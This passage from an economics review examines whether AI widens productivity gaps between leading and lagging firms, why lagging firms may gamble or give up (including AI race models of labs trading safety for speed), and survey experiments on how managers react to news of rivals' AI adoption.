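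The table compares large firms, which have at least 500 employees, with smaller ones. The third row is the first row minus the second. The last row is the executives' direct estimate of the change in output per worker.

| Average change due to AI | Small, 2025 | Large, 2025 | Small, 2026 (expected) | Large, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.54% | 1.04% | 1.82% | 1.83% |
| Employment | −0.01% | −0.01% | 0.08% | −0.70% |
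| Implied revenue per worker | 0.55% | 1.05% | 1.74% | 2.53% |
| Output per worker, estimated directly | 1.67% | 2.10% | 2.97% | 3.06% |

In 2025, AI raised revenue by about twice as much, in percentage terms, at large firms as at small ones. For 2026, both groups expected the same revenue gain, and large firms expected a lead in productivity almost entirely because they planned to employ fewer people. The productivity gain will be real if they do so without losing sales, but small firms could also cut staff.

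Small firms trailed even though the median small firm expected to spend more on AI per employee in 2026 ($357) than the median large firm ($258). Baslandze and colleagues also found that firms that invested in AI gained more than those that didn't, but that investing more heavily added little. This is evidence against the idea that the heaviest users pull ahead of ordinary ones, and it agrees with the results for S&P 500 companies.

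These are the executives' opinions, given in broad bands. The economists counted "increased somewhat (1 to 5%)" as 3% and "little to no change" as zero. They would get an average of 0.6% if one executive in five chose the first answer and the rest chose the second. An executive may also credit AI with sales that the firm would have made anyway.

The executives' direct estimates of the gains in output per worker are also much higher than the gains implied by revenue and employment. Baslandze and colleagues think the benefits take time to show up in sales, and note that the direct estimates for 2025 are close to the implied gains for 2026. But the same executives supplied both numbers, so the match shows only that they expect a delay, and over-optimism would produce the same pattern.

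The American and European studies disagree about where the gains come from. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute them to capital deepening, or more capital per worker, because employment did not fall. But steady employment is equally consistent with the same staff using the same equipment better. Baslandze and colleagues calculate that capital deepening accounts for only about 15% of the gain. The unexplained rest can include better products, higher efficiency and higher prices. Firms that rent AI by subscription add little capital of their own, so the 15% estimate is more plausible for AI buyers.

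Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries at about the same time. Where their questions overlap with those in the American survey, respondents gave mostly similar answers, reporting small changes in productivity so far and expecting moderate ones in the future.

### Buyers and builders

Some firms become less productive after adopting AI, at least for a while. McElheran and colleagues estimated a 2% loss using US census data on factories that adopted AI before generative AI was common. That fits the first part of a J-curve, in which productivity falls before it rises, but adoption that never raises productivity looks the same in its first years. A Canadian study by Vu and colleagues found no significant effect.

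Firms that build their own AI seem to gain more from it than firms that buy it. *AI Users Are Not All Alike* (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2024) compared the two groups in France. AI users as a whole were more productive than other firms, but this was because more productive and more digital firms had chosen to use AI. Among the builders, AI was still linked to higher productivity after the economists accounted for this selection. Builders were also younger and larger, and employed more specialised computing staff. Firms with AI specialists seem to have similar advantages. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) describes work by Babina and colleagues, who measured AI investment by the AI skills of firms' employees. They found that this investment made firms grow faster, mainly through new products, and that larger firms gained most.

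If the French result holds elsewhere, AI before the generative period widened the gap between the few firms that built their own systems and all other firms, but did little to the gaps among firms that bought AI. Generative AI may have changed this. The earlier systems that French firms could buy did narrower jobs than a general assistant does, so the finding that those purchases had no clear effect is weak evidence about today's tools. The builders' advantage may last longer, since it depends on staff that most firms don't have.

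### Firms behind the frontier

Two European studies directly test whether a firm's distance from the frontier changes how much it gains from AI. Both measure AI by counting patents, so they cover firms that develop AI rather than firms that only use it. Both also use data from before generative AI.

Marioni, Rincon-Aznar and Venturini (2024), in *Productivity performance, distance to frontier and AI innovation*, followed firms in 15 countries from 2011 to 2019. They compared firms that obtained AI patents with similar firms that did not, before and after the patents. Productivity at the firms with AI patents rose by 6.2% to 17% relative to the others. The research project UNTANGLED (2022) had reported, from Venturini's work, that companies developing AI were 37% more productive than their peers. The later estimates are probably much lower because comparing the same firms before and after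 removes any lead they already had.

The three economists then added AI to a catch-up equation like the one described earlier. In outline, it has this form:

growth of firm = λ × growth of frontier + β × gap + δ × AI + θ × (AI × gap) + other influences

The coefficient δ, the gain from AI for a firm at the frontier (where the gap is zero), was 2.1 to 6%. The coefficient θ, the extra gain for firms further behind, was 0.3 to 0.7%. A positive θ means that AI helps lagging firms more.

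In NIESR's interview *How Artificial Intelligence Could Narrow the Productivity Gap* (2025), Marioni said that AI "may act as an equalising technology". The paper itself says only that the benefits might be greater for firms further behind. The extra gain for these firms is too small to equalise much. If AI raises the productivity of both firms in the running example by 4%, and the laggard gets another 0.5%, the ratio falls from 1.92 to 1.91. If this happened every year for a decade, the ratio would still be 1.83.

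The gain is also limited to laggards that obtain AI patents, and few do. Kopka and Fornahl looked at EU firms that had applied for a European patent of any kind between 2010 and 2017. The share with an AI patent application was 0.1% among firms with one employee and 15% among those with more than 10,000.

Kopka and Fornahl also asked whether latecomers could use AI to leapfrog the leaders. They separated patents on AI methods, such as a new way of training a neural network, from patents on AI applications, such as a system that inspects parts for faults. For 894 firms, they related AI patents filed from 2010 to 2014 to revenue per employee from 2015 to 2018. They defined the frontier as the top quarter of firms in each industry.

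The paper's headline finding is that smaller firms gained productivity from AI when they were already at the frontier, the opposite of leapfrogging, but this describes only method patents. The further a firm was behind the frontier, the smaller the gains associated with method patents and the larger the gains associated with application patents. Both patterns also varied with firm size. Small lagging firms gained from application patents, while large lagging firms lost from them but gained from method patents.

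There are good reasons to doubt the estimates. Kopka and Fornahl matched each AI firm with five firms that had no AI patents, but the match was poor. The AI firms still had about 2.8 times as much revenue per employee and five times as many staff. A few extreme firms could also account for the results. Three-quarters of the firms had revenue per employee below 354 in the study's units, but the highest figure was 259,187. Because the analysis uses amounts instead of logarithms, one such firm can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. In one version, a single extra method patent is estimated to raise revenue per employee by about 1,800 at a small firm an average distance from the frontier. That increase is about five times the 354 figure, which is hard to believe for one patent.

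The two studies may also disagree partly because one measures gains as percentages and the other as amounts. If AI raises productivity by 10% at both firms in the running example, Marioni and colleagues would find no difference between them, while Kopka and Fornahl would find that the leader gained nearly twice as much. This difference in measurement can't explain the results for application patents, where laggards gained more even in amounts. Marioni and colleagues' results deserve more weight because they compare each firm with its own earlier performance, but even they show only a slight advantage for laggards.

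A 2026 preprint, *Rising Firm-Level Inequality in Europe*, reaches the opposite conclusion. It uses quantile regression, which estimates the effect of AI at different points in the distribution of performance instead of its average effect. In data from 2000 to 2025, the estimated effect rises steadily from the bottom of the distribution to the top. The paper concludes that AI is a key cause of inequality between firms.

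That conclusion goes further than the method allows. The analysis accounts for each firm's usual level of performance, so the top of the distribution may consist largely of ordinary firms having unusually good years. A larger effect there could mean that AI makes good years better, without helping the best firms more than the rest. The single estimate for the 25 years also mixes very different technologies, since few firms used anything called AI in 2000, and the AI they used in 2010 has little in common with what they use now. The result is a reason to look for widening in better data, but on its own it is weak evidence.

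### Market power

AI could raise a firm's measured productivity by letting it charge more. *Competition in the age of AI*, an OECD working paper from July 2026, examines this using several firm-level datasets. Firms that adopted non-generative AI showed no significant rise in market power. Firms with AI patents raised their markups faster, especially in information and communication technology, where firms often sell AI itself.

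Some of the AI builders' productivity lead may therefore come from higher prices. Customers may be paying more because the product is better, which would be a real gain, or because they have no alternative. Studies that rely on revenue can't separate the two.

The OECD paper also finds that sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated. This fits the superstar theory, but large firms can also afford more research, so higher sales may lead to more AI innovation rather than the reverse. AI start-ups attract plenty of investment, but large established firms often buy them, which can give leading firms expertise that might otherwise have helped a challenger.

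The OECD's evidence on generative AI is only descriptive. It is based on how exposed firms are to the technology, and suggests opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms that already have strong capabilities. So far, this evidence doesn't favour either view.

The price of AI also affects who gains from it. According to an OECD policy brief on AI markets, forecasts of higher productivity assume broad access to powerful and affordable tools. The view that AI narrows productivity gaps between firms depends on the same assumption. If a vendor raised the price of an assistant from $30 a month per user to $300, a firm that gains $200 a month from each user would cancel, while a firm that gains $1,000 would keep it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton propose studying how AI suppliers' market power affects prices and structure in the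 industries that buy AI. Their paper is a model and a research agenda, so it doesn't show whether vendors are using such power now.

### Gaps between industries

Some evidence that seems to show leaders pulling ahead is about industries, not firms. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that US output per hour grew by about 2.5% a year between late 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and mid-2025, compared with 1.2% in the 2010s. A few industries account for most of the increase. When the industries were ranked by contribution, the lowest-ranked ones, which make up 64% of the economy, together contributed nothing.

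Productivity grew about two percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was ten points higher. But differences in AI use accounted for only 19% of the variation in this growth, and for less than 3% of the variation in how much industries' contributions to national growth had changed. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers report using less AI. Çakır Melek and Miller caution that causation could run either way.

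None of this shows what happened to gaps within industries. If AI made every software company 10% more productive and did nothing for restaurants, the gap between the two industries would grow, but the best software company would be as far ahead of the worst as before. The gap between software companies could also widen without showing up in the industry's average.

Differences between industries can also affect comparisons of large and small firms. In an earlier version of their paper, Baslandze and colleagues put the 2025 productivity gain at about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. If more of the large firms in their survey are in finance, part of the large firms' lead comes from industry rather than size. The European study avoids this problem by comparing firms in the same country, industry and year.

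### Claims about the top fifth

Consultants often claim that a small group of companies, typically the top fifth, gets most of the value from AI. They usually survey executives, rank their companies by the results they report, and describe what the best performers have in common. This ranking guarantees a wide gap, even if AI helped all the companies equally.

Suppose AI raises profits by 1% at each of 100 equally sized companies. Other events, such as a lost customer or a good product launch, also move profits up or down, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If results follow a bell curve, the top 20 companies will have gained about 8% on average, or 160 points in total. The whole group gained only 100 points, because the other 80 companies lost 60. A consultant who credited every change to AI would report that the top fifth captured 160% of the value.

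A fair test would define the leaders by their productivity before they adopted AI and compare them with other firms in the same industry. Otherwise the top fifth may contain more technology companies, or more executives who rate their own projects highly. The consultants also sell advice on how to join the top group, so they profit from making the gap look wide but possible to close.

### The missing data

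The most direct test would track productivity dispersion within each industry from before ChatGPT's release to the present and check whether it grew faster in industries where firms use more AI. The official US statistics described earlier run only to 2021 and cover only manufacturing, and the international comparisons of frontier firms with the rest stop in 2013 or 2014. The studies that cover the generative AI period measure revenue, opinions or industry averages rather than productivity dispersion between firms.

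Agyekum's paper is about how the gains from AI vary between Canadian firms, but its results come from 20,000 simulated firms, so it does not supply the missing evidence. Agyekum built a diminishing return to AI into the data, checked that the statistical methods could find it, and says that the results are not estimates for Canadian firms. The plan is to apply the same methods to real, confidential business records.

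The planned study would compare firms by the share of their payroll that, before November 2022, went to jobs generative AI could help with. That should reduce selection bias, since firms chose those jobs before they knew about the technology. If the gains shrink as firms use AI more deeply, heavy users would pull ahead more slowly than their use suggests. But exposure to AI doesn't measure how far a firm is from the productivity frontier. An inefficient accounting firm and an excellent one may have equally exposed staff, so the study would also have to sort firms by their earlier productivity to learn whether AI widens the gap.

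Even good data on productivity gaps could mislead if they covered only surviving firms. Suppose five firms in an industry make 100, 120, 140, 160 and 192 units from the same inputs. If AI lets the leader cut its prices and the weakest firm closes, the ratio of best to worst falls from 1.92 to 1.6, although no lagging firm has caught up. Researchers would need to track closures as well as the gap.

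## Why falling behind could make a firm gamble, or give up

Some economists expect a lagging firm to gamble, because only a long shot can catch the leader. Others expect it to give up or wait, because catching up would cost more than it is worth. People who study races to build advanced AI worry most when rivals are almost level, whichever is ahead. These theories concern research, banking and the release of powerful AI systems, so they need adapting before they apply to a firm that only uses AI.

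### One firm, three choices

Suppose a firm is some number of points behind a leader whose score doesn't change. The firm can roll out an AI system carefully, which adds 2 points for certain, or hastily, without tests, which adds 6 points with probability 0.4 and loses 2 points with probability 0.6. Either rollout costs 1. The firm wins 10 if it catches up with or passes the leader, and nothing if it stays behind.

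The hasty rollout adds only 1.2 points on average, so it improves the firm less than the careful one does. But when the gap is 4 points, the careful rollout leaves the firm 2 points short, and its cost is wasted. The hasty rollout gives the firm a 40% chance of winning 10, which is worth 4 on average, or 3 after the cost.

| Points behind | Careful rollout | Hasty rollout | Do nothing | Best choice |
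|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0 | Careful |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 | Hasty |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Nothing |

The firm is careful at gaps of up to 2, gambles at gaps between 2 and 6, and gives up at gaps above 6. So the same managers with the same options could look prudent, reckless or passive, depending only on how far behind the firm is.

All of this depends on the prize for rank. If each point were worth 1 to the firm regardless of its rival's position, the careful rollout would earn 1 after its cost and the hasty one 0.2, so the careful rollout would be best at every gap.

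### Gambling to catch up

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, studied an endless race in which each firm chooses between a steady technology and an erratic one. Under certain conditions, the leader chooses the steady one and the laggard chooses the erratic one. Cabral compares this to the intuition in sport that a losing side has nothing to lose. A football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward for a corner, even though this makes conceding a second goal more likely.

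Other models of races and contests have similar results. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the leader invests more in research, and the follower is more likely to choose the riskier line of research. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* gives the general advice that a contestant should maximise variability in a weak position and minimise it in a strong one.

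*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) explains why the laggard has less to lose. Profits that depend on rank have a maximum and a minimum. A leader far enough in front already earns the maximum, so moving further ahead adds little, while slipping back brings its rival closer. A laggard already earning the minimum has little to lose by falling further behind, but it can gain by catching up.

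Cabral's example is two laboratories looking for a better superconductor, each with a fixed budget and a choice of which ceramic to test. If both test the same ceramic, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same, so the laggard has to test a different one to catch up. Suppose the better ceramic has a 50% chance of working and the worse one 40%. If the leader tests the better one and the laggard the worse, the gap closes by a step 20% of the time and widens by a step 30% of the time. The laggard may accept those odds because it gains more from a step closer than it loses from a step back. In equilibrium, both laboratories vary their choices, but the leader favours the better ceramic and the laggard the worse, so on average the gap grows. Cabral proved this for two firms when the options are almost equally good, and suspects that races with more firms are more complicated.

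For a firm that buys AI, the closest parallel is the choice of system. A laggard that buys the same assistant as the leader and uses it in the same way will share the leader's successes and failures. To overtake the leader, it would need something the leader doesn't have, which may be less proven. People who expect laggards to catch up by copying are thinking of a different case, where the laggard adopts improvements the leader has already finished.

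*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a race that contestants can quit. Two contestants pay a running cost to stay in, and whichever is ahead may win the whole prize at any moment. Each chooses between a safe action, which moves it forward at a constant speed, and a risky one, which moves it erratically. If the risky action is slower on average, the leader never takes it. The follower always takes it, however poor its average return, and drops out once the gap passes a limit. The limit rises with the prize relative to the running cost.

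The follower in Liu's model gambles at any gap, while the firm in the table is careful when it is only slightly behind. They differ because Liu's leader keeps improving. If the leader in the table also gains 2 points, a careful rollout never closes the gap, so the lagging firm gambles at any gap up to 4 and gives up beyond that. A lagging firm should therefore be more tempted to gamble when the leader is still improving than when the leader has stalled.

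Leaders can have reason to gamble too. In Liu's model, when the risky action is somewhat better on average than the safe one, the leader avoids it in the middle of the race but takes it when the follower is close to quitting, to push the follower out.

### Gambling with other people's money

Banking economists call desperate risk-taking "gambling for resurrection". Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) say in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* that economists have used the term for decades, and quote a 2004 paper that calls such gambling one of the "typical behaviors for banks experiencing financial distress".

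Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million but has assets worth only $98 million. If it closes now, the owners get nothing and deposit insurance covers the missing $2 million. The bank could instead make a bet with a 20% chance of leaving it with $120 million and an 80% chance of leaving it with $80 million. On average the bet loses $10 million. But the owners keep $20 million if it pays off and lose nothing more if it fails, so the bet is worth $4 million to them on average. The insurer's expected loss rises from $2 million to $16 million.

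The bank in this example gambles because someone else pays if it fails, and it would gamble even without rivals. Adam Smith similarly argued in 1776 that people whose losses are capped will join ventures in which they would never risk their whole fortune, as *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) recounts. Limited liability gives every company's owners some of this protection, which matters most when the company has little left to lose.

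Weak banks also have reasons to avoid risk. A bank that survives keeps its licence and customers, regulators watch weak banks, and managers have careers to protect. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?*, therefore treat the net effect as an empirical question, and find that distressed banks on average reduced their risks.

An AI failure can also harm people outside the firm. Suppose that, at a gap of 4, a failed hasty rollout does 10 points of harm to customers. If the firm has to pay for all of it, the rollout's value to the firm falls from 3 to −3, and the firm does nothing. If the firm can pay only 3 before going bankrupt, the rollout is still worth 1.2 to it, so it goes ahead.

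How careful a firm is also depends on how it expects to fail, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper about insuring the developers of the most advanced AI. A firm can go under because an accident leaves it with claims it can't pay, or because it earns too little. Firms that mainly risk failing because of low profits tend to have less reason to take precautions. For example, a company with six months of cash left gains little from three months of testing that protects it against a lawsuit two years away. Firms far behind in productivity are probably more likely to be in this position.

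### Targets and survival

Managers may not calculate odds like this at all. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, James March and Zur Shapira concluded that managers respond little to estimates of probability, and that their choices depend on which performance targets hold their attention. Managers also distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling. A manager who draws that line might buy an unproven AI system but refuse to release it untested.

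Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, explain the model that March and Shapira built on these ideas. Managers compare their firm's performance with an aspiration level, based on the firm's past results or on how other firms are doing. They may also compare it with the survival point, at which the firm fails. When results are poor, managers focused on the aspiration level see a gap to repair and take more risk as it grows, while those focused on survival see the firm moving closer to failure and take less risk.

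Audia and Greve propose that managers focus on whichever is nearer, the firm's performance target or the point at which it would fail, and that a firm's resources determine where that point of failure lies. Suppose two firms both earn 6% on their capital and aim for 10%. The larger firm has reserves and would fail only if its return fell to zero, so it is 4 points from its target and 6 from failure. The smaller firm would fail at 5%, only 1 point below its current return. The theory predicts that the larger firm will take more risk and the smaller one less. In data on Japanese shipbuilders, the small firms did become more cautious when they fell behind.

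The banking theory, by contrast, predicts that firms on the edge of failure gamble most. The two theories differ mainly in whose losses they consider. The owner of a failing company may have nothing left to lose, while its managers can still lose their jobs. *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (1980) asked 224 managers about returns below a target, and 71% preferred to take risks. But among 75 of them who also faced ruinous losses, 64% switched to avoiding risk. This suggests that recklessness should be most common at firms that are badly behind but not close to collapse, unless the owners make the decisions.

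### Giving up, or waiting

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes conditions under which an arbitrarily small head start makes rivals quit almost at once, because they can see that they will lose. This can happen when a follower has no way to leapfrog the leader. When research has several stages, a follower stays in the race partly because a gamble at one of them might succeed and put it in the lead.

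In the best-known account of discouraged laggards, tough competition discourages them even when the gap is small. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models industries with two firms that are either level or one step apart. A leader earns a profit and a laggard earns nothing. Level firms each earn part of a leader's profit, and that part shrinks as competition between them gets tougher. Tougher competition therefore reduces a laggard's reward for catching up, because catching up only makes it level, but it increases a level firm's reward for getting ahead.

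The rates at which firms innovate are:

level firm: n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

laggard: m = √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n

Here π is the leader's profit, and h is the rate at which a laggard catches up just by copying. Δ measures competition, from 0.5, when level firms collude fully, to 1, when they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. If π is 0.5 and h is 0, so laggards can't catch up by copying, raising Δ from 0.5 to 1 increases a level firm's innovation rate from 0.71 to 1 and lowers the laggard's from 0.52 to 0.41. Discouraged laggards then take longer to catch up, and industries spend 83% of the time with one firm ahead instead of 73%.

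Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Productivity was also more spread out in the more competitive industries, as the model predicts. The pattern held when they used changes in competition that came from privatisations, merger rulings and the European single market, which had little to do with innovation. The results are consistent with laggards cutting back on research, but they don't show any individual laggard doing so, because the tests compare whole industries.

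A lagging firm that does little may be waiting to copy the leader. In this example, if the copying rate h is 0.5 instead of zero and competition is at its toughest, the laggard's own innovation rate falls from 0.41 to 0.16. Its total catch-up rate, which includes copying, rises from 0.41 to 0.66. AI vendors make copying easier by selling last year's frontier methods as a standard product, so a lagging firm's low spending on AI is weak evidence that it has given up.

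Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that a latecomer also knows more about what customers want and faces more settled regulation. They were writing about AI builders, but an AI buyer has at least as much reason to let others find the faults in a new system. Waiting for this reason slows a firm down but probably makes it safer.

### Close rivals

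Some theorists find that firms take the most risks when neither has fallen far behind. In *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, Cabral and Anderson analysed a race in which firms choose how erratic their progress is but not its average speed. Patient firms play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind, as in Cabral's model. Under one further condition, both firms also take risks while they are close, which soon produces a clear leader.

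*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this kind in AI. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

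Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own to just under 0.3, which gives it about a 30% chance of a payoff of 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 60% chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is just as good, so it has no reason to cut. If the leader chose 0.8, the runner-up would do better by cutting, because it could win with a safety level of just under 0.5 and would expect only 0.4 from losing. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 it chooses 0.2, and a disaster is 80% likely. With a lead of 0.5 or more it takes no risk.

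A widening gap makes this race safer. Askell and colleagues make the same point about races with no finishing line, where a front-runner with a larger lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. In this race, the trailing team's recklessness matters only as a threat to the leader, because only the winner's system gets built. That assumption is unrealistic for firms that use AI, since every firm uses its own system and a failure at the tenth-best bank still harms that bank's customers.

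In the model, disaster is also more likely when teams know everyone's capabilities. With two teams, maximum enmity, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 50% if the teams know no one's capability, including their own. It is 67% if they know everyone's, because teams that find they are almost level cut safety sharply. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

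In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the same model to show what happens when less depends on winning. They suppose the winner has promised part of its profits to good causes that the losers also value. If the winner gives away half, and the teams value that money at 80% of profit they keep, the effective enmity falls from 1 to about 0.56. A leader that is 0.3 ahead then raises its safety level from 0.3 to 0.54.

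Two models from late 2026 separate the effect of a firm's rank from the effect of damage that all firms share. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while knowledge of how to make it safe advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, both race forever. When it is high, one possible outcome is that the follower always races, while the leader goes only a limited distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The follower is then faster than the leader but no less careful, because the risk depends only on the more advanced system and the follower adds no danger until it overtakes.

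In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models AI labs that move too fast because arriving early wins commercial leadership and because each lab bears only part of the risk it creates. In an illustrative scenario, three racing labs go from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts in 18 months, whereas they would take 69 months under a common rule. Gan calculates that the contest for leadership accounts for about 65% of the extra risk of catastrophe, averaged over the order in which the two causes are removed, or 44% if the scenario starts from a lower risk. The inputs are assumptions, and the model compares racing labs with coordinated ones, so it doesn't show whether a trailing lab would be less careful than the leader.

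### What this means for firms that use AI

Most firms that buy AI aren't competing for a single prize. A dentist who takes two years longer than a rival to automate appointment booking still has patients. Rank matters more where a few firms take most of the sales, or where customers compare offers directly, as they do with insurers on a price comparison site.

But even a small prize for rank can change a firm's choice. In the worked example, suppose every point is worth 1 and a firm that catches the leader also wins a prize. At a gap of 4, the careful rollout is worth 1 and the hasty one is worth 0.2 plus 40% of the prize, so the hasty rollout is better if the prize exceeds 2. At a gap of 8, the careful rollout is best, and the firm no longer gives up, because it gains from improving even if it never catches anyone. Ordinary firms may therefore work steadily and carefully when they are very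 far behind, and be tempted to gamble only when the gap is moderate.

Most AI buyers can also try again. In the original example, a firm that is 4 points behind can catch a leader that stands still by making two careful rollouts, which are worth 8 in total. Starting with a hasty rollout, and trying another if it fails, is worth only 4.8. A firm needs a reason to prefer the hasty rollout, such as running out of cash or facing a leader that is improving just as fast.

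The carelessness in these models is a gamble that usually fails but occasionally brings a very large gain. Much careless use of AI probably does the opposite. A firm that stops checking its chatbot's answers saves a little money every month and, once in a while, has a serious accident. Suppose this kind of corner-cutting adds 3 points with a probability of 0.9 and loses 20 with a probability of 0.1. For a firm 3 points behind, it is worth 8, compared with 3 for the hasty rollout and −1 for the careful one. For a firm 4 points behind, it is worth nothing, because 3 points aren't enough to catch up. So skipping routine checks should tempt firms that are almost level with a rival, while firms further back would be more attracted to large, unproven projects. If that is right, a study that looked only for large bets by lagging firms would miss much of the carelessness that competition causes.

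In the AI race models, a disaster ruins everyone, so even a losing team has a reason to want the winner to be careful. But when an insurer's claims system fails, the insurer and its customers suffer, and its competitors may pick up business. Firms that buy AI therefore have little reason to restrain one another, and their caution depends more on whether courts, regulators and customers hold them responsible for their mistakes. Customers may not be much help, since Askell and colleagues point out that they often can't tell how safe an AI system is.

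Finally, the models usually assume that firms can see the gap, although Armstrong and colleagues show that the results can change a lot when they can't. Managers rarely know how productive a competitor is, let alone how much AI has contributed, and have to rely on press reports, consultants and vendors. Suppose the firm in the table is 1 point behind but its managers believe it is 4 behind. They will choose the hasty rollout, which is worth 3, instead of the careful one, which would have been worth 9. If they believe it is 8 behind, they will do nothing and lose a prize they could easily have won.

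## How firms respond to news of rivals' AI investment

Managers often misjudge how much AI their rivals use, and economists have used this to run experiments. They ask managers how many similar firms use AI, tell a randomly chosen half of them the real figure, and then ask everyone about their own plans. Because the choice is random, better-run firms are no more likely than others to get the figure. In an ordinary survey, by contrast, a printing firm might expect its rivals to buy AI and plan to buy it too simply because they have all heard about a good new product for their industry.

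The experiments test for strategic complementarity, a situation in which one firm's adoption makes adoption more attractive to others.

### Robots and AI in Italy

Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, added an experiment to the Bank of Italy's annual survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the relevant questions in spring 2025. Managers estimated what share of firms of similar size in their sector used robots, AI or both. Half of the managers then saw the share of such firms that, according to the previous year's survey, already used either technology or planned to introduce one by the end of 2024. That share ranged from 13% to 61%, depending on sector and size.

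Managers had underestimated that figure by 24.6 percentage points on average, and only 5% had overestimated it by 2.5 points or more. Part of the gap may exist because the survey counted experiments and plans as use, which managers might not have done.

The figure shown to managers, the share of rivals that had adopted or planned to adopt these technologies in 2024, averaged about 38%. Seeing it raised managers' forecast of the share that would use the technologies by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%, which was still below the 2024 figure. Cullen and colleagues estimate that managers gave the new figure about a quarter of the weight and their own earlier guess the rest.

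Among uninformed firms, 37.6% planned to use robots by 2027, compared with 44.3% of informed firms, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. Plans for AI differed little. Informed firms were 2.1 points more likely to plan to use predictive AI, which makes forecasts and classifications, and 0.2 points less likely to plan to use generative AI. Both differences could easily be due to chance, but the estimates are imprecise, and the data are also consistent with increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI.

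Among the firms that had most underestimated their rivals, which should have reacted most, plans to use robots rose by 11.2 points, but plans to use AI still barely changed. Cullen and colleagues suggest that AI plans had less room to rise because about half of the uninformed firms already intended to use AI. They also think that firms may feel less urgency when rivals are only experimenting, as most Italian AI users were.

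The figure also combined robots and AI, so a manager couldn't tell whether rivals were using robots, AI or both. A metalworking firm told that 59% of its peers used "advanced technologies" might reasonably have thought of robots. This makes the Italian result weak evidence that firms ignore news about AI itself.

The experiment shows why simpler surveys mislead. Among the uninformed firms, those that expected more rivals to adopt were more likely to plan to adopt all three technologies themselves. The randomized comparison confirmed that link only for robots.

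### AI in twelve euro-area countries

In *Innovation without Borders* (2026), Baumann, Cullen and colleagues asked only about AI. They used a survey that the European Central Bank and the European Commission run on how easily firms can borrow. The experiment ran from 19 November to 15 December 2025, according to its registration, *Innovation Across Borders* (2025), and the analysis covers 3,316 firms.

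Managers estimated what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, first in their own country and then in Germany, France and Italy together. Half of them received the true figures for both. On average, managers had underestimated the share by 14 percentage points for their own country and by 7 for the three large countries. In every country, managers believed that the large three were ahead of their own, which was often wrong.

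The informed managers expected 27.9% of domestic rivals to invest in AI over the next year, compared with 23.6% among the uninformed. They also expected AI to make up 10.13% of their own firms' total investment over the next twelve months, compared with 8.33% at uninformed firms. For a firm that invests €1 million a year, the difference is €18,000. That money could come from other projects, so the result doesn't mean that firms planned to invest more overall.

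Conversely, managers who had overestimated AI investment by domestic rivals tended to lower their own plans when they learned the truth.

The euro-area and Italian results conflict less than they seem to. The Italian managers said whether they would use AI, while the euro-area managers said how much of their investment would go to it. About three-quarters of the uninformed euro-area firms already planned to spend something on AI, so most could respond only by planning to spend more. Baumann and colleagues, too, found no clear effect on whether firms planned any AI investment.

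### What the 0.57 slope means

The 1.8-point rise is the effect of receiving a message. To estimate how firms react to their rivals, the researchers also need to know how much the message changed managers' expectations, so they estimate the reaction in two stages.

In the Italian robot results, for every 10 points by which a firm had underestimated its rivals' adoption, seeing the actual figure raised its forecast of their adoption by 3.4 points and its chance of planning robots by 2.4 points. Each extra point of expected adoption by rivals therefore makes a firm about 0.7 points more likely to plan robots itself (2.4 divided by 3.4).

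In the euro area, for every 10 percentage points by which a firm had underestimated the share of domestic rivals investing in AI, the information raised its forecast of that share by 2.6 points and AI's planned share of its own investment by 1.4 points, a ratio of 0.54. The ratio is 0.57 after adjusting for the foreign figure that the same managers received. A firm that comes to expect 10 percentage points more of its domestic rivals to invest in AI would therefore raise AI's share of its own investment by 5.7 points, though the data are consistent with increases from about 2.4 to 9 points.

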